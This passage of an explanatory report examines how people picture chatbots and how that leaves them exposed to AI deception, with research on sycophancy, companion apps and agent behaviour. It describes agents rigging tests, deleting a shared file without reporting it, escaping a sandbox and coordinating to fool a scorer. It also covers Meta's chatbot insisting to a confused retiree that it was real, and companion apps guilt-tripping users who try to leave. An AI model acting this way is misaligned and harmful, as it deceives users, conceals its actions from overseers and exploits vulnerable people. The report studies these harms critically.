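| Database | Only if an entry is wrong or old | No | No | No, unless someone pays for placement |
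| Script | Only if a writer put it there | Briefly, until the talk leaves the script | Yes, as stock phrases | Yes, the company's |
| Hidden person | Yes, by mistake or on purpose | No, a human really is there | Yes, as acting | Yes, the writer's or an employer's |
| Word-guesser | Yes, at any moment | Yes, by imitation | Yes, by imitation | No |
| Mind with motives | Yes, when lying pays | Yes, when it pays | Perhaps, but the feeling may be real | Yes, the machine's own |

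The most popular idea, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, prepares people least for deception by AI. Someone who believed it would be ready for an occasional wrong entry but little else. They would not expect a chatbot to pass for a person on Reddit or to tell a lonely user that it missed them.

The belief that a chatbot follows a script is wrong about how chatbots work, but it can help people think about motives. People who picture a script also picture someone writing it, probably for a company, which gives them a reason to ask what the company wants. But they underestimate how flexible the replies can be. If a reply closely fits their own life, they may conclude that no script could have produced it and that they must be talking to a person.

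Even the 6% who imagine a human typist have some protection, since most people know that a stranger can lie or have something to sell. Believing that the chatbot has a mind with motives offers similar protection, but it can lead people to suspect the chatbot rather than its instructions. In the shopping experiments, the model aimed to sell particular products because the researchers had instructed it to. A user who decides that the chatbot is kind and honest may stop looking for any aim, although its operator can change its instructions overnight.

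Participants in the *Siren Song* study often blamed the company rather than the model. When a chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company and 8 the model. When the chatbot supplied academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. The difference seems sensible, because a fake counsellor looks like something a company might choose to build, whereas a false reference looks like a malfunction.

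### What "guessing words" leaves out

People who chose word-guessing in the Searchlight poll picked the best answer available, and this view of chatbots prepares them for fluent text that is false. But word-guessing describes the first step of training better than the later steps, in which ratings shape the chatbot's answers.

Suppose a rater compares a confident answer about a drug's side effects with a hedged one and can't tell which is right. If raters choose the confident answer more often, training makes confident answers more likely, including on subjects where the model has little to go on. Similarly, if raters prefer praise of their business plan to criticism, training makes flattery more likely. Shi and colleagues describe both flattery and confidently stated falsehoods as possible by-products of this training. Either can arise without any developer intending it.

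OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its widely used model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become openly fawning, according to *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026), a guide on The AI Downside, a site that collects criticisms of AI. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers had already found sycophancy in five leading assistants from different companies. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen still had a rate of 17.0% on the sycophancy test and 30.7% on the dark patterns test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the AI safety company's tests.

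Someone who believes a chatbot only guesses words would not expect its errors to lean towards the user's own opinion. A model trained only to predict text might echo its user to some extent, because people in written conversations often agree, but the ratings strengthen that tendency. Someone who expects guesswork might check an answer by asking the question again, and feel reassured when the answer comes back the same. Someone who knows about the ratings would ask again while pretending to hold the opposite view, to see whether the answer changed.

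The poll's description is still accurate after the ratings, because the model is still guessing words and the ratings have only changed which ones it favours. "Patterns it learned" can be stretched to cover that change. A company's hidden instructions also fit the description, since they are more text for the model to continue. But the description gives people no reason to ask who did the rating or who wrote the instructions, which they would need to ask to foresee flattery or a sales pitch.

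### Does a program only follow instructions?

People who think a chatbot follows a script or rules written by programmers reasonably assume that it does only what somebody told it to do. That assumption was true of ELIZA, but it is a poor guide to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as by running code or changing files.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

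Gray Swan's results from December 2026 cover 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8%.

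Cheating does not always refute the idea that programs only follow instructions. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent did as it was told in a narrow sense, since it freed up the space, but the user had relied on an unstated condition that any colleague would have understood. A more accurate belief for cases like this is that an agent may follow the wording of a request but ignore its purpose.

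Other cases are harder to reconcile with the idea. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Britain's AI Security Institute put five leading models through cybersecurity tests, and all five took shortcuts that the rules banned. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Without being told to, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

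The cause is similar to that of flattery. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model can learn to please a rater without being right, or to pass an automatic check without doing the work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate do it.

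AISI, the British institute, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but warns that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify. A user who receives a finished program will usually assume that it works. If the agent rigged the tests, that assumption is false, and the user may have no easy way to find out. Asking the agent may not help much, because when models in the British tests were asked about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

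Some users have noticed such behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them "overeagerness" and 6% reward hacking, which means gaming a score. Nobody has verified the reports, and the people who post on those sites know far more about software than most people do. The reports also don't measure how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

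Experience with one agent can also mislead people about the next. Someone who had worked only with GPT-6.2 Astra could reasonably conclude that agents do as they are told, and would be badly wrong about Gemini 3.8 Flash. Using only one company's agents would not prevent this mistake, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

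## How describing chatbots as companions changes the minds people see in them

The Searchlight poll offered four explanations of how a chatbot answers, none of which was that the chatbot has a mind. Some companies come close to suggesting that it does in their advertising. Replika, for instance, advertises "The AI companion who cares" on its website. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions like this change what people believe about language models.

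### Three videos about one technology

In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly divided them into four groups. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a different video, under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The videos shared a narrator and much of their script, including a passage on how models learn from enormous amounts of text. The machine video also explained how a model predicts the next word, and the tool video listed uses and tips for wording requests. In the companion video, the narrator said that talking to a language model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", and ended by calling the models "social and intelligent beings".

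Everyone then rated current language models on 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together, sorted the capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. "Emotional" is a loose label, because that group also includes having thoughts, intentions and free will.

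Average ratings, on the scale of 1 to 7:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The emotional rating was still only 2.15, far below the middle of the scale, so most viewers seem not to have believed that a language model truly cares about anyone. Some of the rise may have come from viewers repeating what they had just heard, since the instructions told them to draw on what they had learned. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, because the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video.

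The machine video, which explained word prediction, left people seeing about as much mind in chatbots as before. Weizenbaum had expected programs to seem less magical once people understood how they worked. The emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen a lot. Perhaps people were right not to lower them, since knowing how a program produces text doesn't settle what it can do. On average, people who watched any of the three videos were also surer of their ratings than people who watched none, even though the videos portrayed chatbots very differently.

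In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect.

### Seeing intelligence and seeing feeling

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, use one of several schemes for grouping the mental capacities people perceive in other beings. This well-known scheme, from 2007, has two dimensions. Agency covers capacities to do things, such as planning, remembering and communicating, and experience covers capacities to feel things, such as pain, joy and fear. People typically see moderate agency and little experience in a robot, the reverse in a dog, and a lot of both in a human adult. They tend to hold beings with agency responsible for their actions, and to think that beings with experience can be harmed.

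Seeing intelligence in a chatbot and seeing feelings in it might also lead to different kinds of trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot is intelligent has a reason to believe its factual claims. Someone who thinks it feels fondness for them has a reason to believe it is on their side, which matters more when they decide whether to confide in it or suspect its recommendations. If so, people who see intelligence are mostly exposed to false statements, while those who see feelings are mostly exposed to false affection and hidden aims.

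In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for states related to intelligence and 12 for those related to experience. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time. When it contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

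People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who saw more capacity for experience in it took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional machine as volatile or biased. Viewers of the companion video likewise trusted the output of language models less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7).

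*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 interactions. A model's warmth and its apparent understanding of the user predicted how humanlike and trustworthy people found it, and how close they felt to it. Competence also predicted trust, but not how humanlike the model seemed.

These results seem to conflict with the population quiz, in which people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took less of its advice. Part of the explanation may be that people's stated trust differs from their behavior. In the quiz study, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take its advice more often. The subject probably matters too, since a person might ignore a warm chatbot's answer about the population of Colombia but listen to it about a divorce.

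### Does a changed belief change behaviour?

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos also affected how much people relied on a language model. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were correct, and half, including both correct and incorrect ones, contradicted themselves. One response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica has completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies offer it.

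Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference. Average agreement ranged from 74.4% in the tool group to 76.6% in the companion group. People relied less on responses that contradicted themselves, agreeing with 62% of them and 85% of the consistent ones. The gap was wider in the machine group, at 57% against 87%. So explaining word prediction may make people read more carefully even if it does not change how much mind they see in a chatbot.

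Reading more carefully could not have helped participants much in this quiz, because a self-contradictory response was as likely to be right as a consistent one. Participants chose the correct answer about 45% of the time in either case, but only 25% of the time when Theta was wrong. They could notice an inconsistent argument, but had little ability to detect a coherent falsehood on a subject they didn't know.

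As in the population quiz, people who saw more cognitive ability in language models relied on Theta more, while perceived emotion made no detectable difference. The companion video raised cognitive ratings without raising reliance, which is consistent with how weak this link is. Even if the link is causal, a half-point rise in the rating would increase agreement with Theta by only about 1.5 percentage points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The study therefore makes it unlikely that describing chatbots as companions has a large immediate effect on how people answer factual questions, but it doesn't show that such descriptions have no effect on behaviour.

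Using Theta also lowered some people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. In the companion group, those who answered the questions before rating the models gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who rated them first. In the tool group, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. Answering eight questions with a visibly unreliable model undid much of the effect of a flattering description, but only on perceived intelligence. Perceived feeling did not change, perhaps because a model's wrong answer about jellyfish isn't evidence about whether it has feelings.

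### One chatbot with three introductions

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment in which researchers described a chatbot's motives rather than its nature. They had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that it had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, then a powerful language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA. The introduction did not change how the program worked.

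According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the caring group and 79% of the neutral group believed what the researchers had told them, but only 44% of the manipulative group did. The caring group also thought the chatbot gave better mental health advice.

More than half of the people who were explicitly warned about the chatbot dismissed the warning, deciding after half an hour of conversation that it meant no harm. They were right, because the chatbot had no malicious instructions. The 44% is therefore not a sign of gullibility. The experiment didn't test whether people would reach the same conclusion about a chatbot that was trying to manipulate them, but in the shopping experiments, most people failed to notice when a chatbot was doing so.

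People who believed the chatbot cared also wrote to it more warmly, its replies became warmer in turn, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. A language model continues the text it receives, so friendly messages tend to get friendly answers, which the user can take as evidence that the introduction's description of the chatbot was true. The introductions had more effect on people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot than on those who talked to ELIZA, which could answer only from templates. If that pattern holds, current models might make a false description even easier to believe, because they adapt to their users far better than GPT-3 did.

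Banks and Li recently tried something similar with Replika, but with only 46 people, recruited at places such as fairs and a museum. Half read that a companion named Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it had neither. After 15 minutes of conversation, the first group rated Jackie slightly higher as something to bond with, though not as a source of inspiration or meaning. Both groups were mostly sceptical. An initial check found no difference in how the two groups described Jackie, so participants may barely have taken in what they had read.

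### What researchers and the public expect

People who doubt that today's chatbots feel anything may still expect later systems to. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

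Median probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists:

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The public does not clearly trail researchers on whether machines have experiences. Trailing is hard to define here because there is no agreed test for experience in a machine, and building AI systems doesn't make someone an authority on consciousness.

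The public and the researchers disagreed more about which tasks require experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think so for any task on the list. The public's view could badly mislead people who meet a chatbot that is good at comforting them, because they might conclude that it must have feelings to do this so well. Someone with the researchers' view would see a skilled performance and leave open whether the chatbot feels anything.

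Results on this subject are easy to exaggerate. Colombatto and colleagues found that 57% of people attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, but that includes everyone who chose more than 1 on a scale of 1 to 100, and the median answer was 6. The average had been slightly higher in a survey a year earlier. In the video experiments, cognitive ratings for the capacities measured both times fell from 5.58 in late 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. The samples differed in each case, so the declines may not be real, but neither comparison suggests that people see more mind in chatbots as the chatbots improve.

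### Belief or figure of speech

A person who rates a chatbot 6 out of 7 for "remembering things" may mean only that it stores text. People say that a car doesn't want to start, but they don't believe that cars have desires. One participant in *8bit-GPT* (2025), a study in which people talked to a chatbot on an old Macintosh, was willing to use humanlike terms "for the sake of linguistic simplicity" but regarded the program as "fundamentally just math".

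This objection is strongest for the cognitive ratings. A language model literally does computations, and in an ordinary sense it can "know things" without having an inner life. The objection is less convincing for self-awareness or happiness, which are harder to read as shorthand for something a program does. The companion video raised both kinds of rating, so loose language probably doesn't explain all of its effect.

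Behaviour can help show what people believe when their words are ambiguous. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) tested whether people attribute intentions to AI without asking them outright. In the study, 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges in which, for example, one speaker says they ate fried chicken all day and the other replies, "You ate so healthily!" To read this as irony, a person has to assume the speaker meant something other than what they said. Participants read the replies as ironic significantly less often when they believed an AI companion had written them, and their brain responses to the ironic remarks were weaker too. They seem to have attributed some intention to the AI, but less than to a human. However, they might simply have thought that AI is bad at jokes, which is a belief about skill rather than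 about minds.

People's reluctance to hurt a chatbot is harder to explain if their talk of its mind is only a figure of speech. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming it, after which it vividly simulated suffering. They harmed it in an average of only 1.4 rounds, although they were generally sceptical that AI can suffer. People don't normally give up money over a figure of speech. But giving up the bonus doesn't prove a hidden belief that machines can suffer, since people also look away from violence in films. They may just have disliked reading the replies, or disliked being someone who would cause them.

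Some people literally believe that a chatbot is sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots and found that every one of them had treated the chatbot as sentient. One wrote, "I believe your still as self aware as I am as a human". The chatbots often encouraged this. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. The researchers had sought out these extreme cases, so they show that literal belief exists but not how common it is.

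To study beliefs about deception, it may be more useful to ask what people expect a chatbot to do. Researchers could offer users of a companion app money for correctly predicting whether it will advise a lonely customer to cancel an expensive subscription. Users who say "it cares about me" as a figure of speech should make about the same predictions as people who have never used the app, while those who mean it literally would expect the companion to put the customer first, and would miss out on the money if the company had instructed it otherwise.

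## Big sis Billie and the companion apps: simulated relationships

In March 2025 a retired chef in New Jersey packed a suitcase to visit a young woman he thought he had met on Facebook. He had been chatting with Big sis Billie, a chatbot made by Facebook's owner, Meta, which had told him it was real and given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the man's family.

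### What Bue read on his screen

Thongbue Wongbandue, whose friends called him Bue, was 76. He had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and he had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

Nobody knows how Bue came across Big sis Billie, which Meta presented as a supportive older sister. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the whole conversation is about a thousand words long. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. He addressed Billie as a sister at first and never asked for romance, but the chatbot claimed to have feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting. He asked several times whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It later gave him a street address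 and a door code.

Meta disclosed that Billie was an AI, but its chatbot denied it when Bue asked. A line at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", and the chatbot's first few messages pushed it out of view. "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name. Next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Most people who wonder whether a correspondent is real will ask, and a direct answer probably influences them more than small print does, even if they are mentally sharp.

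Linda was right to try to stop her husband from going to the city, but she thought somebody was luring him there to rob him. She hid his phone, and their son called the police, who said they could not stop him. The family learned that an AI had deceived him only when they looked at the phone the day after his fall. When his daughter, Julie, said, "Mom, it's an AI", Linda replied, "It's a what?"

Julie believes her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That seems plausible, because he kept asking whether it was, but nobody can check. His confusion also makes his case a poor guide to how often chatbots fool people in this way. The case does show that some people still believe a labelled chatbot is a person, and that the chatbot itself can lead them to believe it.

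### What Meta allowed and what it changed

Reuters also obtained Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They did not require chatbots to give accurate information, and they did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

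After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the passages on romance with children and called them erroneous. It kept the provisions that allow false information and romantic roleplay with adults. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter found Billie and other Meta characters still suggesting meetings and insisting they were real. Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's online safety, tested Meta's companions and found similar claims. Some companions claimed to have families or to have seen a teenager "in the hallway".

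Meta's later changes mostly concerned teenagers. Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to those characters worldwide while it built a new version. Neither measure would have applied to a man of 76. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the pause came days before a New Mexico trial, which Meta lost, over whether the company had done enough to protect minors on its platforms.

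### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued other companies over deaths, and people often repeat their claims as if a court had accepted them. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida alleged that a chatbot on Character.AI, an app full of invented characters, caused his suicide. The company declined to comment on the suit but told Reuters that it prominently tells users its characters are not real people. Two families allege in another complaint, quoted by 404 Media, that such disclaimers were "designed to not be seen".

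Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, The American Bazaar reported. A settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's new case against OpenAI as part of a growing number. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that it caused a death, because people already in crisis may turn to chatbots for help.

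Character.AI decided in October 2025 to ban under-18s from chatting with its characters. The company said it wanted to set a precedent for putting teenagers' safety first (Fortune, 2025). Companies take precautions for many reasons, including bad publicity, so the ban is not an admission that the claims are right.

### How many people use chatbots as companions

Surveys give very different figures because they ask different questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which Common Sense Media asked American teenagers whether they had ever used an AI companion. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, asked schoolchildren about companionship and about turning to AI in distress. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*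 (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey covering 16 countries. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a sample of adults chosen to match the British census.

| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Using an AI companion at least once | 72% |
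| Common Sense Media, 2025 | The same teenagers | Using one daily | 13% |
| JED Foundation, 2026 | 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 | Using AI for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | Nearly two-thirds |
| Gallup, 2026 | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Using AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
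| Kirk and colleagues | The same adults | Doing so daily | 4% |

The 72% probably includes many teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity. A third of the teenagers in that survey had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person, which may be a better measure of how seriously they take companions. NPR reports that nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds in a new Common Sense survey had also used a chatbot or companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

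Most British adults who sought company from AI used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used dedicated companion apps. A warning about "AI companions" may therefore miss most of the people it is meant for, since they might not think of ChatGPT as one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly their responses encouraged a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

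Few of these young people seem to have replaced their friends with AI. In the Gallup survey, 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as good or bad. However, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and pupils in the JED survey who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health. Neither survey can establish whether the AI use or these problems came first.

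### Knowing that it is software

Users of Replika and similar apps rarely believe, as Bue did, that the chatbot is a real person. Much of the evidence on companion apps suggests that it can affect them anyway, though they could reasonably assume that something they know is fake cannot.

De Freitas reviews several studies of people who are attached to a companion app. In one, 14 Replika users said they talked to the app every day, for anywhere from minutes to hours, and some kept it open while they worked. In another, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, including strangers, so regular use of a chatbot does not by itself produce this closeness.

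In 2023 Replika's owner removed erotic roleplay from the app, and many users felt their companion had become someone else. De Freitas and his collaborators compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes made users angry, but the Replika posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion. People who described their chatbot as a partner were especially likely to write this way.

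Posters on Reddit are probably more upset than the average user, so the researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology on the list, including favourite apps and game characters, but less than a pet. They did not expect to be notably more disappointed. Predictions about a hypothetical loss deserve some caution, but these fit what people wrote after a real one.

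Losing a companion can hurt these users even if nobody deceived them. A company can change or withdraw the companion at any time, and in the worst case, as *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out, a whole platform can shut down.

### What a month of warmth does

People who choose Replika may be unusually lonely or quick to attach, so surveys of them can't show what a chatbot's friendliness does by itself. Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment to test this. They found a pattern in the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding more or less of that pattern. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

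People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. Their users felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference increased over the month. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one, which people found off-putting.

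Ordinary adults who had signed up for a study became somewhat attached to a program within a month. The effects are modest, but they suggest that something fake can still affect the person using it. Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The best evidence of benefit is for short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and others, 2024) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the effect. In a week-long version, loneliness fell after each daily session, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot, perhaps because the daily check-ins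 felt caring.

Some users report much larger benefits. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. The study had no comparison group, but these accounts are still worth taking seriously. Students assigned a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks also reported better well-being than students not assigned one. But when another study assigned people to text either a chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, texting the peer reduced loneliness more. People in the human group had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

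OpenAI and MIT ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine conditions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever participants liked).

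Loneliness fell slightly across the trial, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The differences between conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. None of these differences in loneliness exceeded 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

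People usually quote the finding that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues let participants choose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

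Later work has not settled the matter. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The evidence suggests that companions can relieve loneliness for an hour or so and that some people come to depend on them. Nobody seems to know yet how they affect a typical user over several years.

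### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye to the chatbot before closing it in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

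The researchers tested 200 goodbyes on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying it had to go. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a teasing hint about something the user would miss, or a description of physically holding the user back.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
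|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without these appeals. The audit doesn't establish that the other companies wrote them on purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have had clingy personalities, and a language model trained on human drama can write like a jealous lover without being instructed to retain customers.

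To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five appeals taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

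| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
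| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, makes the effect sound larger than it was because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective appeal kept people for less than an extra minute and a half. In a sample of those who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so part of the measured engagement was people still trying to leave.

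Participants knew that Jessie was an AI, yet about 43% of those in the sample answered politely. One reassured it, "You have been more than enough". Habits learned with people were enough to make them polite, even without the belief, which Bue held, that they were talking to a person.

Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" hint worked, while anger led some people to write back and object to the pushier appeals. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. De Freitas has since proposed that companions keep users partly by making them feel responsible for a creature in distress. That may be true of people who have had a companion for months, but the guilt result does not support it for short conversations. Another experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but that range is too narrow to show whether the proposal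 holds for long-term users.

### A product built to keep people there

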